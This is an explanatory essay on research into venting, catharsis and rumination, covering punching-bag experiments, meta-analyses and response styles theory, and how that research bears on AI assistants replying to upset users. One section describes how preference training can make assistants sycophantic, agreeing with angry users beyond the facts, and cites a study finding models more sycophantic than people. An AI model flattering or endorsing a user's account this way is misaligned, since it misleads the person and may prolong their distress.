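# What research on venting and rumination implies for how AI assistants should reply to upset people

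## What venting and rumination are, and why an assistant's reply matters

Venting is expressing anger or distress to feel relief, not to solve the problem behind it. People have long vented to friends, partners and diaries, and many now also vent to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which reply immediately and usually warmly. Psychologists have studied venting for decades, along with rumination, the related habit of dwelling on a problem. Most of this research wasn't about AI, but it is relevant to how an assistant should reply to someone who is upset.

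An analyst might write to an AI assistant, "My manager presented my report to the directors as his own. Four months of work. He's a thief, everyone in that room knew it, and I just sat there." The assistant could soothe her by saying that four months is a long time and that of course this hurts. It could agree that he stole her work and add that people like that don't stop. It could offer another view, perhaps by asking whether the directors already knew who had written the report. Or it could help with a next step, such as a short email asking the manager to put her name on the cover before the report goes any further.

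A reply can soothe, reframe, endorse and offer practical help in one paragraph, which is partly why the differences are easy to miss. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) scored soothing, reframing and endorsing separately in a model's replies to Reddit posts, but they had no category for practical help.

### The terms, applied to the analyst

Her message mixes facts with an appraisal, which is a person's interpretation of an event, including who caused it and who is to blame. Other people in the room could confirm that the manager presented the report, but her claims that he is a thief and that everyone knew are appraisal, and much of her anger depends on it. If she learned tomorrow that he had credited her in a covering note, she would interpret the same meeting differently and probably be less angry.

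Validation means telling a person that their feeling is understandable ("I can see why you're so angry") without judging the facts or who is to blame. Endorsement means agreeing with the person's account of what happened, why, or who was wrong ("He used you"). The two are easy to confuse in practice. "You have every right to be furious after what he did to you" sounds like validation, but saying "after what he did to you" accepts her account of the manager. Chi and colleagues divide endorsement further, coding agreement about causes (he did it to get promoted) separately from agreement about other people's conduct (he is a thief).

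Reframing, which psychologists also call reappraisal, means offering or prompting a different interpretation of an event. The question about what the directors knew is a mild example. The new interpretation isn't necessarily more accurate, since managers do take credit for other people's work and the assistant has only the analyst's message to go on.

Whether she is venting depends on what she wants from writing, since the same complaint could also open a request for advice. If she expects to feel less angry after getting it all out, she is relying on catharsis theory, the claim that expressing anger discharges it and so lowers later anger and aggression. Experimenters have tested that claim, sometimes by having people hit punching bags. Such tests partly concern arousal, the bodily activation, such as a raised heart rate, that accompanies anger and fear. The analyst's heart may be pounding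 as she types, and typing could slow it or keep it racing.

Now suppose she is lying awake at two in the morning, replaying the meeting and asking herself why people always do this to her. She is ruminating, which means thinking repeatedly and passively about her distress and its causes and consequences. She isn't venting, because she isn't expressing anything to anyone, and she isn't planning, because she is no closer to deciding what to do. Venting can turn into rumination, for instance if her tenth message to the assistant goes over the same ground as her first. Co-rumination is when two people repeatedly go over problems together and focus on negative feelings, as the analyst and a colleague might if they discussed the manager's latest offence every lunchtime. Psychologists coined the term for people, and it is not obvious whether it also applies when one of the two is a machine.

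A conversation can bring relief without recovery. Relief is feeling better during the conversation or just after it. Recovery is a lasting reduction in the distress a person feels when they recall the event or encounter it again. The analyst might feel much better when she closes her laptop at midnight, but still feel her stomach turn when the manager says good morning on Monday. A conversation that made her think about her own silence in that room might instead hurt at the time and leave her calmer a week later.

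### How many people do this

The survey question closest to the analyst's situation comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025, the team asked 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever gone to a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. After weighting to match the population, 19.2% said they had, and about one in twelve did so at least monthly. The team's earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, found 13.1% with slightly different wording. The later paper dates that survey to 2024, but the earlier paper's methods section gives February and March 2025. If the different wording doesn't explain the rise, it took eight or nine months.

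In a February 2026 survey, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Older adults do so far less, with the share falling from 20% of people aged 18 to 29 to 2% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

Surveys that ask broader questions count more people. In May 2026, YouGov screened American adult internet users for Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, and 27% had what the university counts as emotional or social interactions with AI. Of those users, 26% had, like the analyst, talked to AI about problems in their work relationships, which comes to roughly 7% of adults online. About half of the users (51%) reported relief, agreeing that talking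 to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset.

The British government's AI Security Institute found that one in three people in Britain uses AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, with nearly 10% doing so weekly and 4% daily, according to eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In that survey, 68% had asked AI for advice, which could include help with homework, and 33% had used it as a companion.

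The lowest estimate comes from a spring 2025 survey of 24,132 students, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reported that only 2.7% had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year. The students' average age was about 14, and a student that age who complains to ChatGPT about a teacher may not think of it as mental health support.

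Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, reviewed the published figures and found that they ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users. Their own estimate is 27%, but they have little confidence in it because the surveys draw on such different data and share no agreed definitions. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists two surveys of about 1,800 US adults each, in which 24% and 35% had used language models for mental health purposes. Both figures are well above Pew's 10%, although Pew's phrase, "emotional support or advice", is, if anything, broader. Wording therefore can't fully explain the differences between surveys, and who answered probably matters too.

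A cautious estimate is that at least a tenth of American adults, and about a fifth of young adults, have done something like what the analyst is doing, and that far fewer do it every week. Even these figures may be too low, because someone who opens an assistant to fix a slide and ends up complaining about their manager might not remember it as seeking support.

### What shapes the reply

The analyst never sees how the developer trained the model or what instructions come before her message, but both have a large influence on the answer she gets.

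Preference training adjusts a model towards replies that people or other models rate higher. The developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text, so it could follow the analyst's message with anything from sympathy to a lecture. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a rater picks the better one. After many thousands of these choices, the developer typically trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply a rater would pick. The developer then gradually adjusts the assistant to make replies with high predicted scores more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the pairs.

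If raters even slightly prefer the reply that calls the manager a thief, training can turn that preference into a habit of agreeing with angry people, without anyone writing a rule to that effect. This is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts warrant. Raters also read a reply once and judge it immediately, so their ratings can reflect whether it would feel good to receive, but not how the analyst feels on Monday. Users' own ratings call for the same caution. Among the young people who had asked chatbots for advice, 91.7% found it somewhat or very helpful, but McBain and colleagues warn that this may reflect flattery more than the quality of the advice.

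A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or company places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It changes the text the model responds to, not the trained model itself, but even a couple of sentences can change its replies substantially. Chi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer each of 2,991 Reddit posts three times, once with no instructions, once in the role of the writer's close friend, and once in the role of a licensed therapist. Both role prompts made the replies more soothing. The friend prompt also produced more endorsement and less reframing, while the therapist prompt did the reverse. Because the model answered every post under all three conditions, differences between the posts can't explain the result.

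### Reading the numbers

Psychologists measure anger on many different scales, so they often report the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The usual form is Cohen's d:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who vented average 60 on a 100-point anger scale, people who sat quietly average 50, and the standard deviation is 20. Then d is (60 − 50) ÷ 20, or 0.5. Reversing the subtraction would give −0.5 for the same difference. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average venter is angrier than about 69% of the people who sat quietly. By a common rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A small effect can still matter when it comes from something millions of people do.

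Chi and colleagues compared venting posts with advice-seeking posts by the same 14,040 Reddit users. The venting posts had more all-or-nothing language (d = 0.66, a medium-to-large difference) and less tentative language (d = −0.34).

Hedges' g is d with a correction for small samples, which tend to exaggerate d slightly. For two groups, it is approximately d × (1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9)), where N is the total number of people. With 40 people, the correction reduces d by about 2%, so d and g can be interpreted the same way for most purposes.

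A correlation, written r, describes how closely two measures move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other. In the Reddit replies, soothing and reframing correlated at 0.31, so about 10% of the variation in one went along with the other. Endorsement and soothing correlated at only 0.04, so a reader could hardly predict from a reply's warmth whether it took the user's side on the facts. We can't tell from a correlation alone what causes what. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but its researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had made them lonelier, or something else had caused both.

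Chi and colleagues found that replies to venting posts scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on endorsement than replies to advice-seeking posts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.38. A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected an estimate from a limited sample. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed the interval the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Zero is well outside the interval here, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

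An interval that includes "no difference" is easy to misread as evidence that two groups are the same. Among the young chatbot users in the American survey, McBain and colleagues found that the odds of monthly use were 1.16 times as high for females as for males, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.58. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the data fit equal use, but they also fit odds about half as high or more than twice as high for females. They are therefore weak evidence either way. Even a narrow interval doesn't correct for a badly worded question or a sample of the wrong people.

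### A listener that is always there

Most of the research on venting and rumination is about people hitting punching bags, friends talking over their troubles, and listeners responding well or badly. Because these studies don't involve machines, it is an open question whether their findings apply to an AI assistant that is always available and inclined to agree.

Some of these findings should carry over to AI assistants fairly easily. Replaying the meeting affects the analyst's anger in the same way with or without a listener. Findings about friends and listeners are less certain to carry over, because a friend gets tired, goes to bed, may have met the manager, and has other things to talk about. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions and found that people valued AI because it was always available, anonymous and non-judgemental,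 and because they didn't feel they were burdening anyone. Long complaints to friends may end because friends lack these qualities. On agreement, The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people’s relationships* (2026) describes a Stanford study in which 11 leading models were 49% more sycophantic than people.

An assistant also differs from a friend in ways that could help. It has no grievances of its own to add, so part of what happens when two friends co-ruminate may be missing. Developers can also change how it replies. And it is usually not the only source of help: 92.1% of the English students who used chatbots for mental health support had also had support from elsewhere. But in the American survey, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice had told nobody about it, so their friends had no chance to question what it said.

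## Does expressing anger reduce it?

The belief that anger needs an outlet goes back at least to the 1890s, when the Viennese physicians Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud were treating patients for hysteria, a diagnosis that then covered paralysed limbs, fits and many other symptoms with no obvious physical cause. They traced the symptoms to distressing events that the patients had never properly reacted to. They reported that a symptom disappeared if the patient recalled the event vividly, felt the emotion again and talked it through. They also thought that people remember an insult differently if they answered it, even only in words, than if they put up with it, as the analyst did when she "just sat there" while her manager presented her report.

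### Two theories with opposite predictions

Bushman's *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002) traces the hydraulic model of anger to Freud's ideas. In this model, frustration produces anger, which builds up like pressure in a closed system until something releases it. According to the model, people who never let any anger out eventually explode, so it is better to let it out a little at a time. Catharsis theory follows from this model. The idea has spread beyond psychology. Bushman mentions a Missouri billboard that advised parents to hit a pillow or a wall instead of their children, and a catalogue advertisement for a punching toy with a clear pocket for a photo.

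Breuer and Freud themselves thought a grievance could also fade without emotional release, because the person connected it with other ideas, for instance by setting the facts straight or reflecting on their own worth. This is close to reframing.

Leonard Berkowitz proposed the main rival account, cognitive neoassociation theory. In *Frustration-aggression hypothesis* (1989), he revised a 1939 theory that frustration leads to aggression, arguing that frustration does so only to the extent that it feels bad. Penn State's *Chapter 9*, a textbook chapter on anger, describes the steps. An unpleasant event, such as an insult, hunger or a hot room, produces a bad feeling, which automatically activates two networks in memory, one for attacking and one for escaping. Each network connects feelings, thoughts, memories, facial expressions and bodily reactions, and any one of these can set off the others.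 At first the person feels only a rough form of anger or fear. Conscious thought about causes and blame comes later, and can strengthen the feeling, weaken it or turn it into a different one.

In a 1981 experiment, Berkowitz and two colleagues had women judge another woman's solutions to a problem while keeping one hand in very cold (6°C) or lukewarm (23°C) water. They could reward her with money or punish her with noise. The experimenters told half of them that punishment would help her and half that it would harm her. Among women who believed punishment was harmful, those with a hand in cold water gave her fewer rewards than those with a hand in lukewarm water (18.0 on average, against 25.0), even though she had not caused their discomfort. The women in cold water also reported more anger and irritation. But the women rarely punished her, and the amount of punishment did not differ significantly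 between the groups, so the only evidence for aggression is that they gave fewer rewards.

Suppose the analyst hits a cushion while picturing her manager's face. According to catharsis theory, this is the best thing she could do, because she is releasing her anger at the person who caused it. Berkowitz's theory implies that it is about the worst, because the hitting and the face both activate the attack network. This reminds her of other times he took credit and other things she wishes she had said, which keeps her angry.

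Berkowitz's theory has less clear implications for talking, because talking can involve the later, more deliberate kind of thought. Berkowitz also reported experiments in which paying attention to their bad feelings could lead people to regulate how those feelings affected their behaviour. Typing "I'm furious, and I think it's because I said nothing" might therefore have a different effect from typing "He's a thief" for the fifth time.

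### The early experiments

Hornberger published one of the first tests in 1959. Someone secretly working with the experimenter insulted the participants. Half of them then pounded nails for ten minutes, and afterwards everyone had a chance to criticise the person who had insulted them. The participants who had pounded nails were more hostile than those who hadn't.

By 1973 the psychologist Albert Bandura was calling for a moratorium on catharsis theory and on venting in therapy. Four years later, Geen and Quanty reviewed the experiments and concluded that venting does not reduce aggression and may increase it. According to Bushman, they did find that expressing anger can lower bodily arousal, but only if people direct it at the person who provoked them and don't expect retaliation. Taking it out on a substitute did not lower arousal. Macmillan's *39.1 Anger*, part of a psychology textbook,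 also cites experiments from 1966 and 2008 in which people sometimes calmed down after retaliating.

Calming down by acting aggressively may make people more aggressive later. *Keep Out!*, an article about "anger rooms" from the International Society for Research on Aggression, describes a study in which people whose heart rates fell more after an aggressive act were more aggressive on the next occasion. One explanation is that people learn to repeat what made them feel better. But the finding is a correlation, and people who are comfortable with aggression might show both patterns anyway. Even so, the finding is a reason not to treat relief as proof that the anger has gone.

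Geen and Quanty's exception is of little help to the analyst, because her manager could easily retaliate and an AI assistant is not the person who provoked her. But complaining about someone to a third party is quite different from hitting a substitute, so their conclusion about substitutes may not apply to her either.

In 1999, Bushman, Baumeister and Stack tested whether venting works for people who believe in it. Students who read a message in favour of catharsis were keener to hit a punching bag than students who read a message against it. In a further experiment, students who read the message in favour and then hit the bag were more aggressive afterwards than those who read the message against and hit it. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, students who hit the bag also chose louder and longer blasts of noise for someone else than students who had no chance to hit it. In *"Blowing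 Off Steam" May Not Reduce Anger*, a news report on the study, the researchers called media messages that promote catharsis possibly "worse than useless". If believing in venting made it work, the students who had just read in its favour should have been calmer. But the message may also have made aggression seem more acceptable, so their behaviour doesn't show whether their anger fell.

### The punching-bag experiment of 2002

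None of these experiments showed whether it matters what people think about while they vent. Bushman designed his 2002 experiment to find out. He recruited 602 students. Two refused to hit the punching bag, which left 300 men and 300 women.

Each student wrote a paragraph on abortion and got it back with comments from a fictitious fellow student. The ratings were near the bottom of the scale, and a handwritten note said it was one of the worst essays the reader had ever seen. A third of the students then put on boxing gloves and hit a 70-pound punching bag while thinking about their critic, with a photo of the supposed critic on a screen. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, with a photo of someone exercising. Both groups could keep punching for as long as they liked. The last third sat quietly for two minutes while the experimenter pretended to fix a computer.

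Bushman measured anger by having the students rate how well 15 adjectives, such as "annoyed" and "furious", described them at that moment, from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely). He measured aggression with a 25-round reaction game against the critic. Before each round, the student chose how loud a blast of noise the critic would hear if the critic lost, from silence up to 105 decibels. The winner also controlled how long the blast lasted. Bushman combined loudness and length into a single score, with zero roughly the average for all students. Half the students rated their anger before the game and half after it, and the order made no significant difference.

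| Average score | Sat quietly | Hit the bag, thought about fitness | Hit the bag, thought about the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 26.25 | 27.32 | 29.78 |
| Aggression | −0.21 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Positive mood | 29.61 | 29.71 | 30.11 |

The students who thought about the critic were angrier than those who sat quietly (d = 0.31) and those who thought about fitness (d = 0.22). They were also more aggressive than those who sat quietly (d = 0.30). These effects are small to moderate, but they are the opposite of what catharsis theory predicts.

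Students who hit the bag while thinking about fitness were not statistically significantly angrier than those who sat quietly. Their aggression fell between that of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. Positive mood was about the same in all three groups, so hitting the bag did not cheer people up.

Bushman nevertheless concludes that hitting a punching bag can increase aggression even in people who are thinking about something else. The results neither establish this nor rule it out. The difference in anger between the fitness group and the quiet group is about d = 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.3, so the data are consistent with no effect but also with an effect nearly as large as the main one.

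Physical exertion does not explain why the students who thought about the critic were angrier, because they hit the bag fewer times than those who thought about fitness (112 times on average, against 128). The groups differed in the photo on the screen and what the experimenter told them to think about. One man in the group that thought about the critic got angry enough to punch a hole in the laboratory wall.

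The experiment had no group that sat quietly and thought about the critic, so it can't show whether the harm came from thinking alone or from thinking and punching together. Other experiments have found that dwelling on an offence keeps people angry even without physical activity, so thinking alone is the more likely cause.

The anger was also fairly mild. Dividing the average scores by the 15 adjectives gives about 2.0 per adjective ("a little" on the form) for the group that thought about the critic and about 1.75 for the quiet group. Bushman measured anger only after the students had hit the bag or sat still, so the experiment can't show that anyone's anger rose. Everyone may have been cooling down, with the students who thought about the critic cooling more slowly. Either possibility counts against catharsis theory, but telling the analyst that venting will make her angrier is a different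 claim from telling her that it may delay her calming down.

A defender of catharsis could also object that hardly anyone in the experiment wanted to hit a punching bag. Only 6% of men and 1% of women chose it as their favourite of ten activities, and the experimenter had to ask the rest to agree to it. But the analyst opened the assistant because she wanted to complain.

### What happens across many studies

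*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined the results of 154 research reports covering 10,189 people. It separated calming activities, such as deep breathing, meditation and yoga, from arousing ones, such as running, cycling and hitting things. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' g, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Negative numbers mean less anger, hostility or aggression.

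| | Calming activities | Arousing activities |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.63 (−0.82 to −0.43) | −0.02 (−0.13 to 0.09) |
| People provoked during the study | −0.22 (−0.45 to 0.00) | −0.07 (−0.34 to 0.20) |
| People not provoked | −0.68 (−0.90 to −0.46) | −0.01 (−0.14 to 0.12) |
| Students | −0.57 (−0.78 to −0.36) | 0.33 (0.03 to 0.63) |
| Non-students | −0.64 (−0.88 to −0.40) | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) |
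| Laboratory | −0.51 (−0.66 to −0.37) | 0.26 (0.00 to 0.51) |
| Field | −0.68 (−0.95 to −0.40) | −0.17 (−0.28 to −0.07) |

On average, arousing activities made almost no difference to anger. This counts against catharsis theory, which predicts that at least some of them help, but it doesn't support the claim that letting off steam generally makes people angrier either. Punching or kicking an object had an average effect of −0.13 (−0.30 to 0.03), a slight decrease in anger that was not significant. That average comes from only seven results, and Kjærvik and Bushman advise caution with fewer than ten. They also didn't separate people who thought about an offender while hitting things from those who thought about something else, which was the distinction that mattered in 2002.

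The average effect was close to zero, but effects varied widely. Jogging was associated with more anger (g = 0.71) and ball sports with less (g = −0.36), perhaps because people enjoy playing. Students became angrier after arousing activities, while non-students became slightly less angry. Kjærvik and Bushman suggest that this may be because students are under more stress. But laboratory and field results differed in a similar way, and laboratory participants are usually students, so the two differences may partly overlap. A student pedalling an exercise bike alone under observation and a teenager playing football every week for a term are both doing something arousing, but there is little reason to expect the same effect on their anger.

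The result for people who had been provoked matters more here than the headline figure for calming activities. When an experimenter had made people angry, the effect of calming activities was about a third as large (−0.22), and its confidence interval just reached zero. Kjærvik and Bushman write that calming down worked even for provoked participants, but this figure doesn't support so confident a claim. Only 18 results involved provocation, compared with 265 that didn't. Many of the 265 probably measured whether a course in meditation or relaxation made people less irritable in general, which is different from helping someone who is already furious.

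There are other reasons to treat −0.63 as an upper estimate. The effect was large when people rated their own anger (−0.68), but small and not significant when someone else, such as a parent or teacher, rated it (−0.10). Kjærvik and Bushman point out that other people can't see feelings directly, but people who have just finished a relaxation course may also report the improvement they expected. Only seven of the 299 results on calming came from preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to their methods and predictions before they start.

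Lowering arousal may not fully explain why calming activities reduce anger and aggression. Activities that also targeted people's thinking, such as mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, reduced them about twice as much (−0.73) as those that didn't (−0.34). Activities led by a digital device still had an effect of −0.40, so people don't seem to need a human instructor to benefit.

Public statements about this research tend to claim more than the data support. In *It Might Be Time to Rethink How We Handle Anger*, an article about the meta-analysis, Bushman says there is "not a shred of scientific evidence" for catharsis theory. *Angry?*, from the University of Arkansas, reports an earlier review by the psychologist Jeffrey Lohr and colleagues, who concluded that expressing anger doesn't reduce aggressive tendencies and probably makes them worse. The evidence supports the claim that it doesn't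 reduce them well. The claim that it makes them worse holds for students in laboratories and for people who think about the offender while they hit something, but not for arousing activities in general.

Applying these findings to conversation is a bigger step. Kjærvik and Bushman searched for studies of verbal expression, using terms such as yelling, writing, journaling and trolling, but the arousing activities for which they report separate results are all forms of exercise, sport or hitting. *Psychological Self-Help*, an online self-help book, objects that researchers have counted almost any expression of emotion as catharsis, and that hitting a bag while thinking about a rude student is nothing like what happens in therapy. This is a fair objection to using the 2002 experiment against talking therapies, but it doesn't show that talking works or justify the advice to punch a pillow.

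### Putting anger into words

Some evidence about verbal venting comes from rant sites, where anonymous users post complaints. The psychologist Ryan Martin and his colleagues reported two small studies of these sites in *Anger on the internet* (2013).

The researchers first surveyed 32 visitors to rant sites. About three quarters of them posted rants, and all of those who did said they usually felt calm and relaxed afterwards. The visitors also tended to be angrier than most people and to express their anger in more harmful ways. Gray (2013), in *Ranting on websites may just make you angrier*, presents this as a sign that ranting may make people angrier in the long run. It might, but angry people are also more likely to visit rant sites, and a one-off survey of 32 people can't show whether ranting made them angrier. Most of them also said they hoped other users' replies would validate how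 they felt, so they weren't only looking to vent.

In the second study, students spent five minutes reading other people's rants and five minutes writing their own. Most were in a worse mood after each task. But nobody had provoked the students beforehand, so they had to find something to be angry about. The study may therefore show that ranting can put a calm person in a bad mood, rather than what it does for someone who is already furious. All the students also did the same tasks, so no comparison group wrote about something neutral.

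In the first experiment of *Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper*, Kanaya and Kawai (2024) angered 50 Japanese students with insulting comments on an essay. The students then spent three minutes writing down what they thought about the comments and why they felt that way, after the researchers promised that nobody would read it. Half of the students then crumpled up the paper and threw it away, while the other half put it in a plastic folder on the desk.

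Anger fell in both groups. On a scale from 1 to 6, it fell from 3.34 to 1.87 among the students who threw the paper away, which was not significantly different from their level before they were made angry. Among those who kept the paper, anger fell from 3.45 to 2.64 and stayed above its original level. A second experiment, in which students shredded the paper, found the same pattern. Kanaya and Kawai think that throwing away the paper felt like throwing away the anger.

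A study of 50 people is too small to establish that explanation. The students who threw the paper away ended up much less angry than those who kept it (d is about 0.9), but the test of whether anger changed differently in the two groups only just reached significance. Kanaya and Kawai's second analysis of the same question was inconclusive by their own standard.

The students who kept the paper also became less angry, even though they had spent three minutes writing about the insult. This suggests that going over an offence doesn't always keep anger going. The instructions may have helped, since they asked the students to work out why they felt as they did, which is closer to analysis than to ranting. But the experiment had no group that only waited, so the students might have calmed down just as much without writing anything.

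## How going over a problem again prolongs distress, and when it helps

In Kanaya and Kawai's study, students spent three minutes writing about why an insult had upset them, and they were calmer afterwards. The analyst lying awake at two in the morning is also asking why, but she may well feel worse an hour later. Psychologists who study rumination have tried to explain this difference, at first mostly for sadness and depression and later for anger.

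### Response styles theory

The psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema developed response styles theory in the late 1980s. According to the theory, how people respond to a low mood affects how bad it gets and how long it lasts.

Lyubomirsky, Caldwell and Nolen-Hoeksema (1998), in *Effects of Ruminative and Distracting Responses to Depressed Mood*, explain how rumination could keep a low mood going. The person first turns her attention to the mood, its causes and its possible consequences. She often does this deliberately, because many people believe looking inward will help them understand and solve their problems (Lyubomirsky and Tkach, 2003, *The Consequences of Dysphoric Rumination*). To answer a question like "Why do I feel like this?", she has to search her memory, and a low mood makes unhappy memories easier to recall. The analyst might remember two other meetings where someone talked over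 her, but not the afternoon when the same manager praised her work.

She then uses those memories to interpret her situation and predict what will happen next. She may also treat her mood as evidence, reasoning that her job must be hopeless if it makes her feel this bad. The problem looks bigger and harder to control, so she thinks of worse solutions or doesn't try any. On Monday her name is still missing from the report, which gives her another reason to feel low and more to think about at night.

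Lyubomirsky and colleagues tested the memory step in four experiments. The first included 72 students, 38 of whom had reported a moderately depressed mood on a questionnaire. Some students spent eight minutes thinking about prompts such as "your current level of energy" and "why you turned out this way". The others thought about things like clouds forming or the Mona Lisa's expression. None of the prompts mentioned bad feelings, and judges rated the two sets as equally neutral. The students then listed memories from their lives and rated how positive and negative each one was.

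| | Low mood, ruminated | Low mood, distracted | Not low, ruminated | Not low, distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in depressed mood (9-point scale) | +0.86 | −0.95 | +0.44 | −0.44 |
| Depressed mood afterwards | 5.12 | 2.52 | 2.62 | 2.00 |
| Memories: positive minus negative rating | 0.03 | 0.98 | 2.83 | 2.77 |

Students who already felt low felt worse after ruminating and better after distracting themselves. Among the other students, mood did not differ significantly between the two tasks. This pattern appeared in all four experiments, so it is fairly solid for students in a laboratory.

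The evidence about memory is weaker. In the first experiment, Lyubomirsky and colleagues compared the low-mood ruminators with the other three groups combined, and two of those groups may have had happier lives. A fairer comparison is with the low-mood students who distracted themselves, but that difference is only about d = 0.4, and with 38 people it could easily be due to chance.

The second experiment was more convincing. Students recalled specific happy and unhappy events, and independent judges rated the memories. Among low-mood students, the unhappy memories of those who had ruminated scored 5.92 out of 7 for negativity, compared with 4.95 for the memories of those who had distracted themselves. In the third experiment, the low-mood ruminators were the only group who said that bad events happened to them more often than good ones. In the fourth, students thought aloud, and their memories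 included "Everyone passed the test except me".

In 1995, Lyubomirsky and Nolen-Hoeksema tested how rumination affects problem solving. Low-mood students who ruminated came up with less effective solutions to hypothetical problems than those who distracted themselves. After eight minutes of distraction, low-mood students did as well as students who weren't in a low mood. This suggests that the ruminating students' weaker solutions didn't reflect a lasting lack of skill, and that it may be better to plan after a break.

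### Brooding and reflection

Laboratory experiments can measure the effects of eight minutes of rumination, but not whether people who ruminate a lot become more depressed over months. Researchers usually study that with questionnaires. On the standard one, people rated how often the item "think about how sad you feel" applied to them, which is close to rating how sad they were. Some of the link between rumination and depression might therefore arise because the two measures overlap.

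*Rumination Reconsidered* (Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema, 2003) dropped 12 of the 22 questions because they overlapped with depression. The remaining ten split into two groups of five, brooding and reflection. Brooding includes thinking "Why do I have problems other people don't have?" and wishing a recent situation had gone better. Reflection includes writing down one's thoughts and analysing them, or going somewhere alone to think about one's feelings. The question the analyst asked at two in the morning, why people always do this to her, is close to brooding.

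The team used interviews with 1,130 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area, who had answered the questions twice, a year apart.

| | Brooding | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with depression at the time | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Correlation with depression a year later | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Coefficient for later depression, after adjusting for initial depression and the other type of rumination | 0.16 | −0.06 |

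The five brooding questions correlated with current depression almost as strongly as the full questionnaire did (0.48), so overlapping wording doesn't explain most of the link. The last row is the most informative because it compares people who started out equally depressed. Those who brooded more tended to be more depressed a year later, but the effect was modest; the coefficient for initial depression (0.51) was about three times as large. Initial depression also predicted more brooding and reflection a year later, as we would expect if low mood and rumination reinforce each other.

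The evidence on reflection is harder to interpret. People who reflected more were slightly more depressed at both interviews, and the relationship became negative only after the statistical adjustment. *How do Rumination and Social Problem Solving Intensify Depression?* cites later studies in which reflection either predicted less depression or made no difference, and one with conflicting results. It seems safer to say that reflection does little harm than that it protects people.

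Treynor and colleagues also found that people who felt less control over their lives tended to brood more (r = −0.26), while their sense of control was almost unrelated to how much they reflected (r = 0.05). This fits the analyst's position, since she can't make her manager admit anything and can't send the email at two in the morning.

The link is stronger in meta-analyses than in the one-year study. In 2010, Aldao, Nolen-Hoeksema and Schweizer combined 114 studies of how people manage their emotions and found that rumination had an average correlation of about 0.5 with symptoms of mental illness. But most such studies measure rumination and symptoms at the same time, so they can't show which came first, and some use the questions that Treynor and colleagues dropped.

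Nolen-Hoeksema later revised part of her theory, concluding with Wisco and Lyubomirsky in *Rethinking Rumination* (2008) that rumination predicts the start of a depression more consistently than how long it lasts. So the evidence that rumination deepens a low mood is stronger than the evidence that it prolongs a depressive illness.

### Going over an offence

When Rusting and Nolen-Hoeksema ran similar experiments with angry students in 1998, rumination made the students angrier, while distraction either lowered their anger or left it unchanged. Anger might have worked differently, since an angry person is usually thinking about someone else.

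*Chewing on It Can Chew You Up* (Bushman, Bonacci and colleagues, 2005) tested whether ruminating makes people take their anger out on someone else. In the main laboratory experiment, 385 students solved anagrams. Half had hard anagrams and loud music, and a recorded voice told them off three times for not speaking up. All the students then wrote for 20 minutes, either about the study so far, including their thoughts and feelings about the people in it, or about the campus layout. A fictitious partner then gave their anagram work a mildly critical or mildly favourable review. Finally, the students decided how much very hot sauce the partner, who hated spicy food, had to eat.

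Among students who had been through both the telling-off and the criticism, those who had written about the study served more hot sauce than those who had written about the campus, a moderate effect (d = 0.68). Among the other students, the topic made no significant difference. Bushman and colleagues left out 38 students who had served more than 25 grams, roughly the most aggressive tenth, but these students were spread fairly evenly across the conditions, so leaving them out probably didn't create the result. A smaller experiment with 42 students found the same pattern when it measured aggression by harsh job evaluations instead of hot sauce, and another found it after eight hours of rumination.

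The students wrote for 20 minutes about an unpleasant experience and the person responsible, which is quite close to what the analyst does when she types out the meeting. If writing affects her the same way, she might later snap at a colleague who asks a harmless question about slide 12. But the students wrote because an experimenter told them to, and nobody answered them.

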